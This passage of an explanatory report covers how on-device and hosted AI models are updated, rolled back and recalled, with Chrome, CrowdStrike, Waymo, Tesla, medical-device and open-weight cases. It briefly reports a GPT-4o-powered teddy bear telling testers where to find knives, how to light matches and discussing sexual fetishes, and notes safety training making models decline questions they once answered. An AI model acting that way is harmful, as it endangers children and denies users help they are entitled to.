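With a correlation of just 0.01 between them, 10,000 actions provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. A developer can make up for some of the lost information by testing the agent in simulated companies, but the simulations contain only the situations that someone thought to include. A hosted agent with millions of customers has much less of this problem, because it encounters their varied situations and its developer may still be able to log them all.

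Logs don't prevent errors from going unnoticed either. If the purchasing agent misreads a contract and orders the wrong part, the order looks ordinary in the log until someone checks it against the contract. But the developer still has the evidence when someone does check. A fleet's maker could get some of the same benefit by having each device keep its own records for a few weeks. When the maker learns of a new fault, it could then have each device search its records and return only a count of matches.

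## How is a model on a device updated, and how can an update go wrong?

Once the phone's vendor learns that its summariser drops the word "not", it trains the model on more sentences with negations, tests the compressed version that phones will run, and adds a digital signature to the file. In a staged rollout, the vendor then sends the update to a small share of the phones and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Each phone downloads the file, checks the signature, switches to the new model and may run a short test. If the new model is worse, the vendor needs a way to return to the old one, called a rollback.

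### How Chrome updates its model

Chrome uses the Gemini Nano model on desktop computers for tasks like summarising pages and detecting scams. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the first download usually starts when a web page calls one of the browser's AI functions. Chrome runs a small graphics program to estimate the computer's speed, then chooses a version of the model with about 4 billion parameters, one with about 2 billion, or none.

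Chrome looks for a new model each time it starts. If it finds one, it downloads the whole model rather than just the changes, because the weights can differ a great deal between versions and applying changes to such a large file can be slow. It keeps using the old model during the download, then switches to the new one without restarting. A request running during the switch can fail. Chrome also deletes the model if the disk gets too full, even in the middle of a session, so features that rely on it may become unavailable.

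Some features, such as proofreading, need a small LoRA add-on, and Chrome checks for new add-ons every day. Each add-on belongs to one version of the base model, so a new base model needs new add-ons. An add-on that runs with the wrong base model may give worse answers without an error message. tianpan.co's *The On-Device LLM Problem Nobody Talks About*, a blog post for engineers, recommends giving a single version number to the model, its add-ons, its prompt and the software that runs it, and testing them as one unit.

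Website developers have little control over updates to Chrome's built-in model. In the developer forum thread *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, Ellis (2025) asked whether a site could use an older model. A Google employee replied that it could not, and that Chrome deliberately hides the model's version from web pages. If an update breaks a site's feature, the developer can't go back to the old model or use the site's code to identify which visitors have the new one. Google's documentation doesn't describe a rollback or a staged rollout for new models, though Google may use both.

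### How Apple's approach differs

Apple's on-device model, which comes with the operating system, changed twice in 2026, with iOS 26.4 and iOS 27. Both times Apple told developers to retest their prompts with the new model, and the first time it also advised them to keep separate prompts for each version if necessary. A prompt tuned to one model may work less well on a newer model, even one that follows instructions better.

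| | Chrome | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| When the model changes | After Chrome finds a new version at start-up | When the user updates the operating system |
| How a developer can identify a user's model | Web pages can't | From the operating system version and, since iOS 27, the kind of device |
| Whether a developer can keep the old model | No | No, though users who don't update still have it |

Chrome's approach can get a fix to users faster. Apple's gives developers more warning, since they can try a test release of the operating system before the public gets it, but users don't get a corrected summariser until Apple releases the next system update and they install it.

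### The dispute over Chrome's 4 GB download

In May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff accused Google of putting an AI model file of about 4 GB on people's computers without asking. The evidence in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* comes from a Mac that logged every file it created. Hanff had set up a new Chrome profile for an automated survey of websites, and no person had ever typed or clicked in it. On 24 April, Chrome created a folder for the model and filled it within 15 minutes. Smaller models for text safety and for routing prompts arrived at about the same time. Chrome's records also listed one attempt to validate the new model, which Hanff takes to mean that Chrome ran it.

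Hanff reported that Chrome downloads the file again if the user deletes it, and argued that the installation directly breaches the EU's ePrivacy Directive. The directive requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for, and Chrome works without the model.

Google replied, according to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, that Chrome had offered the model since 2024 and used it for scam detection and other features without sending data to the cloud. Chrome removes the model when a computer runs low on resources. In February, Google began adding a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads and updates. Engadget's reporter noted that Hanff seemed to have missed this setting. The reporter found the file on one Mac but not on two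 other computers, though it appeared on one of those after a Chrome update. When the reporter deleted the file from the first Mac, it came back within minutes.

That Privacy Guy answered that the law requires people to opt in, so an opt-out is not enough. Hanff added that the setting appeared only after the download. In the test profile, the same rollout flag controlled the setting and the download.

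The two sides agree on most of the facts. Google did not claim to have asked before downloading the model, and its documentation may explain the download in Hanff's untouched profile. According to Google, in a fresh profile with scam detection on, a page can trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. The legal question is whether a built-in security feature counts as something the user requested. A browser could avoid much of the problem by asking once before the first download and then installing fixes automatically.

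Hanff also estimated the carbon cost of sending the file:

4 GB × 0.06 kWh per GB × 0.25 kg of CO₂ per kWh = 0.06 kg per device

For 500 million devices, that comes to 30,000 tonnes. The number of devices is a guess, because Google doesn't publish it. But whatever the true total is, each new version adds much of it again, because every update is a full download.

### Why vendors release updates in stages

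Suppose a new model has a fault that occurs once per 10,000 device-days, and the fleet has a million devices. An update stage has a 95% chance of showing the fault after about three times that interval, or 30,000 device-days. The number of days a stage needs is therefore about 30,000 divided by the number of devices in it.

| Share of the fleet | Devices | Faults per day | Time to a 95% chance of at least one fault |
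|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 30 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 3 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 7 hours |
| 100% | 1 million | 100 | 43 minutes |

Releasing an update to a small share of devices first limits the number of faults that occur while the vendor reacts. If the vendor needs five days to receive a report, find the cause and stop the rollout, about five more faults occur in that time with a 1% stage, compared with about 500 with a full release. The last column shows that a full release reveals the fault sooner, in under an hour, but the number of faults needed to discover the problem is the same for every stage size, since about three occur on average during the time in each row.

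If three days on 1% of devices pass without a fault, the vendor can move to 10%. Three days without a fault at 10% would rule out, with 95% confidence, any fault more common than one in 100,000 device-days. If the vendor hears about only one fault in ten, the 1% stage takes a month instead of three days. A trial only on fast computers would also not test the smaller model that Chrome gives to slow ones.

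When an update fixes a fault, releasing it slowly leaves most devices with that fault for longer. Suppose the old model fails once per 1,000 device-days. In a fleet of one million devices, keeping it on 99% of them for three days allows about 3,000 more failures. A vendor might accept that if the fault produces clumsy summaries, but not if it stops a car from braking. For a braking fault, it may be better to restrict the feature while testing the fix.

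### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike skipped the small first stage and caused one of the largest computer failures on record. Its Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, so an error there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor small content files about new attack techniques without changing the program itself. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), one of these files, released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, caused the sensor to read memory beyond the end of its data, which crashed Windows. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number of affected machines at more than 8.5 million. Airlines, banks and hospitals were among those affected.

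A bug in CrowdStrike's program for checking content files let the faulty file through. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company said it had relied on that check, on tests of this type of content in March, and on earlier successful releases. Loading the actual file on a few Windows computers would probably have exposed the error.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. But many of the others crashed every time they started, so they couldn't download a correction, and people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the release.

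CrowdStrike then added the missing memory check to the sensor and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. Baran's *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* also lists staged deployment of content files and more customer control over when to install them.

Staging would have worked unusually well here because the fault was immediate and obvious. Sending the file to 1% of the affected machines first would still have crashed about 85,000 of them, but the other 99% would have kept running. A model that drops "not" is much harder to catch through staging. A vendor can do as much damage with a data file as with a program. An AI product's weights, add-ons and filter lists are all data files, so they need the same tests and staged releases as code.

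### Rollbacks and devices that are rarely online

To undo an update, a device needs either a stored copy of the old model or a connection to download it again. A stored copy of Chrome's model would take another 4 GB, and many devices have no dependable connection. In an October 2026 study on a Raspberry Pi, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis divide deployments into five groups, from those that rely on the cloud to air-gapped ones, which have no physical link to an outside network. Someone has to carry updates to an air-gapped device on a memory stick or similar medium.

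The study tested updates to the documents that an offline assistant uses to answer questions, though most of the same checks would apply to new model weights. The Raspberry Pi took about 29 minutes to prepare 950 passages for search, but under 5 milliseconds to verify a package that someone else had prepared. Even a very cheap device can therefore check its updates carefully.

Checking only the signature and the files' hashes lets some bad packages through. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried nine kinds of bad package, and these two checks stopped three: one from an unknown signer, one with an altered passage and one with a mismatched index. The checks accepted the other six: an old version, a reissue of the current version, an expired package, one built for different search software and two signed with a key that the publisher had cancelled.

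A fuller set of checks rejected all nine and took almost no extra time. It required a higher version number than the installed one, an expiry date in the future, compatible software and a key that was still valid. The researchers' first version of these checks wrongly accepted a package signed with the cancelled key if the package was labelled as using the current one. They found this flaw during a review and fixed it. However, as their poisoned documents showed, no check of this kind can reject a bad update that the publisher has properly signed.

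An attacker can also leave a device with a known flaw by blocking new updates. The device can't detect this by checking version numbers, because it never receives the higher number. It can detect it by checking an expiry date, but only if its clock is right.

The rule against old version numbers stops attackers from reinstalling a flawed model, but it also blocks an ordinary rollback by an honest vendor. To restore its old model, the vendor has to sign it again under a higher version number.

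### When a better model gives worse answers

A new model can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. Researchers call each such case a negative flip:

negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all test cases

As with quantization, flips in the two directions can cancel out and leave accuracy almost unchanged.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Apple, measured how updates change individual answers, using models from 2023 and earlier. The researchers fine-tuned an old and a new base model for the same task, as an app developer would after an update. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong and about 10.4% went from wrong to right.

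MUSCLE trains an add-on for the new model to reduce these flips. At each token of the training text, it trains the add-on to stay close to the new model if the add-on's prediction is correct, and to the old model otherwise.

| Update | Test | Accuracy before and after the ordinary update | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7%, 72.9% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
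| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8%, 78.0% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | School maths | 30.0%, 48.2% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | School maths | 3.4%, 30.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The method worked best when the two models were about equally accurate. In the last row, it also lowered accuracy by three points, because it relied on a model that got only 3.4% of questions right. In the first row, accuracy rose to 79.5%.

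On summarizing conversations, the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 lowered the score in 55% of cases, and MUSCLE reduced that to 40%. Many of these drops may be trivial, because the score counts words shared with a reference summary. For the same reason, a missing "not" would barely change the score. A vendor that wants to avoid such errors needs test cases written to catch them, and should keep every past failure in the test set.

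Later work has found no easy way to predict which answers will get worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions. On harder maths and on code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same answer often helped. Sheng and Lu divide negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives higher rates. The 10.3% above would become 14.1% by their measure.

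Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, for only one of the three updates they highlight, because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. A phone would have to store both models to do this.

Other researchers try to prevent flips during training. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) keeps an image classifier's decisions clear-cut for old categories when a developer adds new ones, but this can make the classifier learn the new ones less well. Safety improvements can also cause flips. A model that learns to decline unanswerable questions may start declining some it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) therefore limits how many correct answers the model may lose as it learns to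 decline. Vendors could apply a similar limit to new guardrails.

### Small safety patches

A vendor may not want to replace a 4 GB model to correct one kind of bad behaviour. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a patch that does not change the model's weights. The patch is 50 "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers that the software places before every prompt as if they were words. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the patch has about 205,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's parameter count. At 16 bits each, they take up 0.4 MB, about a ten-thousandth of Chrome's 4 GB download.

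The vendor trains the patch on a safer model's written answers and needs nothing else from that model. Training first makes the old model imitate those answers, then makes it more likely to give them than its own. On prompts chosen to provoke abusive text, the patch lowered a toxicity score by 69%. A LoRA add-on with about 200 times as many parameters lowered it by 73%, but slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch. Patches also brought the resistance of three models quantized to 4 bits to harmful requests close to that of the safer models.

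Patches can interfere with each other. In an experiment by Arif and colleagues, the toxicity patch alone cut the rate of toxic output from 100% to 43%, but combining it with a patch against gender bias made it less effective. Averaging the two returned the toxic rate to 100%, and training a second patch on top of the first gave 83%. The best compromise was to continue training the first patch on both problems, which gave 58%. A vendor that issues a patch for every new complaint could therefore undo earlier repairs, so it has to retest all of them each time.

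Such patches seem well suited to managed devices, and Chrome's daily check for add-ons shows that a vendor can deliver small files this way. They offer little protection on the plumbing firm's laptop, where the employee could leave the patch out.

### What a certified update guarantees

The method from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keeps an update inside a region of weights where a chosen property provably holds. The certificate covers an average over one kind of input, such as a model's accuracy on English product reviews. The researchers estimate that average from a sample, so they have to allow for sampling error. For a score between 0 and 1, with *N* test examples and an accepted chance β that the guarantee is wrong, the allowance is:

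√(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify 90% accuracy, the vendor must show that every model in the region would score at least 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, 91.2% is enough.

A certificate for average accuracy still allows individual answers to flip. It also doesn't cover inputs unlike the sample or guarantee that the model learns the new task. An update that changes nothing would pass if the original model met the standard.

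The method is also harder to use on large models. It calculates the worst output that any weights in the region could produce, and this estimate becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper. In a deep network, the method may allow almost no change to the early layers. Certificates therefore look more practical for a small classifier, such as a guardrail, than for the language model it protects.

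### How regulators allow changes after approval

Some products need a regulator's approval before sale, and a later update could change what the regulator examined. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan for authorisation in advance. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

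A plan for a program that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans might allow retraining with images from new scanners. It could require a minimum accuracy for each scanner and a limit on negative flips. The maker couldn't use the same plan to make the program start looking for tumours. Plans like this suit regular improvements but are less useful for an urgent repair that nobody foresaw.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021 and applied in the European Union and several other markets, requires a carmaker to have an audited system for managing software updates. The carmaker has to record which software each type of vehicle uses and assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval before release. For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation, and the carmaker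 must inform the user. If installation fails, the vehicle has to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

This last rule would help with a failure like CrowdStrike's, but not with a lane-keeping model that installs correctly and steers worse than the one it replaced. The carmaker has to catch that problem in testing. The United States does not apply the regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles and can usually send an update without prior approval, though an update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall.

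Both systems work best when the product's maker controls the model. A medical app that uses a phone's built-in model could behave differently as soon as the user updates the operating system, before the app's maker has finished the tests in its plan. The maker could avoid this by supplying its own model with the app, but would then have to make and distribute every fix itself.

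## Can a faulty embedded model be recalled?

A company can usually recall a faulty model if it still controls the devices or servers that run it. But a recalled product does not always go back to its maker. When Waymo recalled its robotaxis in June 2026, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) first reported that the company was pulling almost 4,000 of them off the road. The cars were still carrying passengers, and the article now ends with a correction.

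A recall can involve four actions. A repair fixes the fault in the model. A restriction keeps the model in use except in the places or for the tasks where it fails. A shutdown stops the model everywhere, and a removal takes the product itself away from shops and users.

| Action | Hosted model behind a product | On-device model managed by a vendor | Open-weight model that nobody manages |
|---|---|---|---|
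| Repair | The provider replaces the model for everyone | The vendor sends an update, which each device has to install | The developer can publish a better version, but holders decide whether to use it |
| Restriction | The provider or the product's maker blocks certain requests | The vendor disables a feature or limits where it works, on devices it can reach | Only the holder can do it |
| Switching off | The provider stops running the model or suspends the product's maker | Possible if the vendor built in a way to do it and the device is online | Only the holder can do it |
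| Removal | The product's maker stops sales and collects what it has sold | The same | A website can delete its copy, but not anyone else's |

A restriction is often the quickest of these, because the company only has to know where the model fails. To repair the model, it also has to find out why the model fails there.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's cars are close to the ideal case for recalling an on-device model. The company owns the whole fleet, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to install an update, and it knows which software each car has.

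*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the first freeway recall to incidents in Phoenix. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

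The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and could use freeways without a human driver.

Waymo described the repair in an amended filing to NHTSA on 2 July. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began sending the software on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it.

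In the autumn, cars started entering closed lanes again. The next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These probably include three cars entering a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The following day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

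Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes marked closed by cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued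 everywhere.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering the same 4,488 vehicles. The first was for the closed lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a final remedy. The second was for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update that repaired this fault on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

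### Why the published figures differ

Waymo filed five recalls in less than a year, and news reports sometimes confuse them.

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | State of the repair at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Nearly 3,000 in the later inquiry | All vehicles updated |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | All vehicles restricted, final repair in development |
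| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted, repair about to begin or just begun |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving restricted, final repair in development |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals | The same 4,488 | All vehicles updated |

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* rounds 3,871 to "nearly 3,900", and ABC7 rounds it to "almost 4,000". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that also gave 3,871 for the November recalls, but that appears to be the June number carried over. The November total is higher partly because it includes cars with the sixth-generation driving system. Adding the two November recalls together would count every car twice.

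The June filing is dated 17 June, but NHTSA's acknowledgement dates Waymo's report to 12 June, so the published filing may be a revised copy. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) dates the return to 30 July. Both dates could be right if Waymo drove on freeways for a month before it offered those trips to the public again.

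### Quick delivery and uncertain repairs

Waymo restricted its fleet within a day of the May incidents. The software repair took until 29 June, six weeks later, to reach every car. That is still fast for a recall of almost 4,000 vehicles. In an ordinary recall, many owners never take their cars to a dealer.

The repairs themselves were less successful. Cars entered construction zones after the changes in April, and they entered closed lanes after both the new software in June and the update of 6 November. The June software may have made such entries rarer, but outsiders can't tell without figures for how far the cars drove on freeways. Waymo treats the autumn incidents as a new defect. The California department saw a connection, and told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions for "similar incidents" in May.

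The detection rule for rare faults helps explain why Waymo could believe a repair had worked. Eight incidents in 37 days, in a fleet of at most 4,488 cars, is about one per 21,000 vehicle-days. A 95% chance of seeing at least one incident requires three times that, or about 62,000 vehicle-days. The whole fleet accumulates that many in two weeks, but a trial with 100 cars would need about 20 months. The real rate on freeways was probably higher, because some cars would have spent little or no time on them. But several cars sometimes entered the same closure, so there were fewer than eight independent incidents. A trial could easily miss the fault unless Waymo sent its test cars to construction zones.

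The school-bus recall had a similar problem. Every affected vehicle had the new software by the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so the share of products repaired, the usual measure of a recall, was 100%. Yet school officials in Austin counted at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the repair in November 2026, most of the known violations dated from after the update. A regulator should therefore ask how often the fault still occurs, as well as how many devices have the repair.

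### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall was much larger, covering just over 2 million vehicles, most of them privately owned. NHTSA was concerned that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive or to stop them from using automatic steering on unsuitable roads. A repair therefore had to change drivers' behavior as well as the car's.

Tesla sent the repair over the air. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the repair was adequate. It had learned of crashes in updated cars (20 by the following month), and its own early tests of updated cars had raised concerns. The owner had to opt in to part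 of the repair, and a driver could easily reverse that part.

The inquiry was still open in late 2025, more than 18 months after it began. Even a good repair might prevent only some of the crashes, so twenty crashes among 2 million cars don't establish that this one failed. To measure the repair's effect, NHTSA would have to compare crashes before and after the update over similar amounts of driving with Autopilot on, and allow for Tesla's other software changes in the same period.

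Waymo could respond to a doubtful repair by keeping its cars off freeways. Tesla could similarly have disabled automatic steering on unsuitable roads, but owners had paid for the feature and many would have objected. A company that sells its devices has to consider what it promised buyers when it decides how far to restrict the devices.

### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices often come soon after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

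Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, or 60%. Another 44 involved a delay or loss of function, and most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. To sell a device in the US, a maker usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and often doesn't have to run new tests on patients.

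These figures don't measure how often AI models fail, because the FDA's list includes scanners and monitors with AI features, and a recall may concern a cable or an ordinary program. The FDA also uses "recall" for both correcting a device on site and removing it, so the total doesn't show how many hospitals lost the use of a machine. Little-used devices may have faults that nobody has reported. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which could reflect hurried launches, wider use or better reporting.

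The timing is still a good reason to watch a new device closely in its first year. It also supports the FDA's use of change plans agreed in advance, because a maker that has prepared a way to test and release corrections can respond sooner to an early fault.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, used a hosted model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published in November 2025. The bear told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in detail.

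OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models because the company had broken OpenAI's policies. FoloToy withdrew its Kumma bear from sale, then its other toys, and announced a safety audit. About a week later the bear was back on sale, and FoloToy said it had tested and strengthened its safeguards. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the toy's settings page now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models.

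Stopping sales did not affect the bears that children already had. OpenAI, which provided the model, had more power over those than the toy maker's shops did, because it could cut off every bear that used its models without knowing where any of them were. But OpenAI could not repair the rest of the product, because FoloToy controlled the bear's instructions and filters. FoloToy could also have connected the toys to another company's model.

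The suspension also applied to the whole account, so it could have disabled a harmless toy along with Kumma. A provider that can identify separate products under one account can suspend only the faulty one.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no complete list of who holds a copy and cannot change or delete those copies.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a family of models called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to complete a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the weights, and 404 Media reported that they were soon sharing them again on other pages. The withdrawal mainly made the official copy harder to find.

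Several partial measures remain:

- The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version. Holders who want a safe model may switch, though this does nothing about people who want the fault.
- Repositories such as Hugging Face can delete the model or put a warning on its page. They can also do this for recorded descendants, but their records have gaps.
- Programs for running local models can warn users when they load a file with a known hash. This would miss altered copies.
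- Companies that host the model, or have built it into their products, can replace it.
- A developer can sometimes enforce its licence against an identifiable company, but hardly against an anonymous user.

Replacing the model in commercial products and hosting services probably protects the most people, because most people use models through a product that somebody else maintains. This only works if companies can find out which of their products contain the model. These measures could remove much of the danger from accidental faults, such as a tendency to give wrong drug doses. They are much less effective against deliberate misuse, because people who want a dangerous ability have little reason to give it up.

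A developer could try to make a model stop working unless it received regular permission from a server. If the weights are open, users can change or remove this check. If the weights needed a secret from the server to work, the model would no longer be open in the usual sense.

### Who could misuse a remote shut-off?

If a company can switch off dangerous devices remotely, it can also switch off safe ones, and so can anyone else who gains access to the controls. In 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin used a colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. The dealer had fitted the cars with remote immobilisers to stop customers who missed payments from driving. The system could not stop a car that was already running, which probably prevented much worse harm.

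The manufacturer may also misuse a shut-off. In December 2023, the Polish security group Dragon Sector reported finding code in trains made by Newag that locked them after they had been in competitors' repair workshops. Newag denied adding any such function. A government could also order a manufacturer to disable devices in a region where people were protesting, or an attacker could disable a hospital's devices and demand a ransom. These risks grow with the size of the fleet, because one set of controls reaches more devices.

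Makers can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve a shut-off, keeping the signing keys offline, and limiting how many devices one command can affect. Each precaution also slows the response to a real emergency. A sensible compromise would let a small team restrict a feature quickly but require wider approval to disable whole devices.

People can suffer when a device stops working. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working. Moxie needed a hosted language model to converse, and parents had to explain to their children that a robot they were fond of would no longer talk. Embodied later helped people run a replacement server themselves. That would be a poor remedy for a dangerous model, because it gives owners control that the company can't take back.

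For some devices, an abrupt stop is more dangerous than the fault. A lane-keeping system that switches off in a bend could cause a crash, and a robotaxi that stops where it is may block an ambulance, as Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco showed on a larger scale. A car therefore needs to warn its driver and hand over control, or find a safe place to stop if it has no driver. A medical device may need a simpler program that takes over when the model stops. Makers should test these fallbacks as carefully as the model, because every device may need them at once.

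For devices that are often offline, a maker can replace the shut-off command with a permit that expires unless a server renews it. With a seven-day permit, a disconnected device could run a faulty model for a week at most, but a device with a sound model would also stop after a week offline. That might be acceptable for a toy, but the midwives in Zanzibar use an offline reference app because they can't count on a connection, and an expired permit could remove the app just when they needed it. If expiry instead triggered a prominent warning and blocked only the riskiest questions, such as those about drug doses, they could keep using the rest of the app.

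## When do thousands of devices fail at once?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. On average, one robot fails per day. If the failures are independent, ten or more robots fail on about one day in ten million, or roughly once every 25,000 years. If the failures are fully correlated, all 1,000 robots fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years, and none fail on other days. The average is one failure per day in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell how likely a mass failure is.

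Even a little correlation makes a mass failure much more likely. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 fails on one day in 1,000. Of these failures, 99% have a cause that affects only that robot, such as a flat tyre, and 1% come from a fault that stops every robot at once. The correlation between any two robots' failures is then only about 0.01, but the shared fault stops the whole fleet on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. Losing all 1,000 robots in a day is about 90 times as likely as losing ten or more would be if the failures were independent.

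Mass failures are also harder to deal with. A crew that can repair five robots a day would rarely fall behind if failures were independent, but it would need 200 days to repair the whole fleet if every robot failed at once.

### How many independent models is a fleet worth?

A company might hope that several models will correct each other's mistakes. How much they can do so depends on the correlation *r* between their errors. The formula is the one that discounts an agent's correlated actions in monitoring. *N* models are worth this many independent ones:

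effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

If *r* is 0, the models are fully independent and the effective number is *N*. If *r* is 1, they are worth a single model. Dividing the top and bottom by *N* gives:

effective number = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r)/N)

As *N* grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, so the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million models count as no more than two independent ones. The formula measures how much averaging the models' answers reduces error, but not the chance that they all fail together, which also depends on what causes the failures.

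*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Ten copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and the market price combined their views. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%. Raising the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference.

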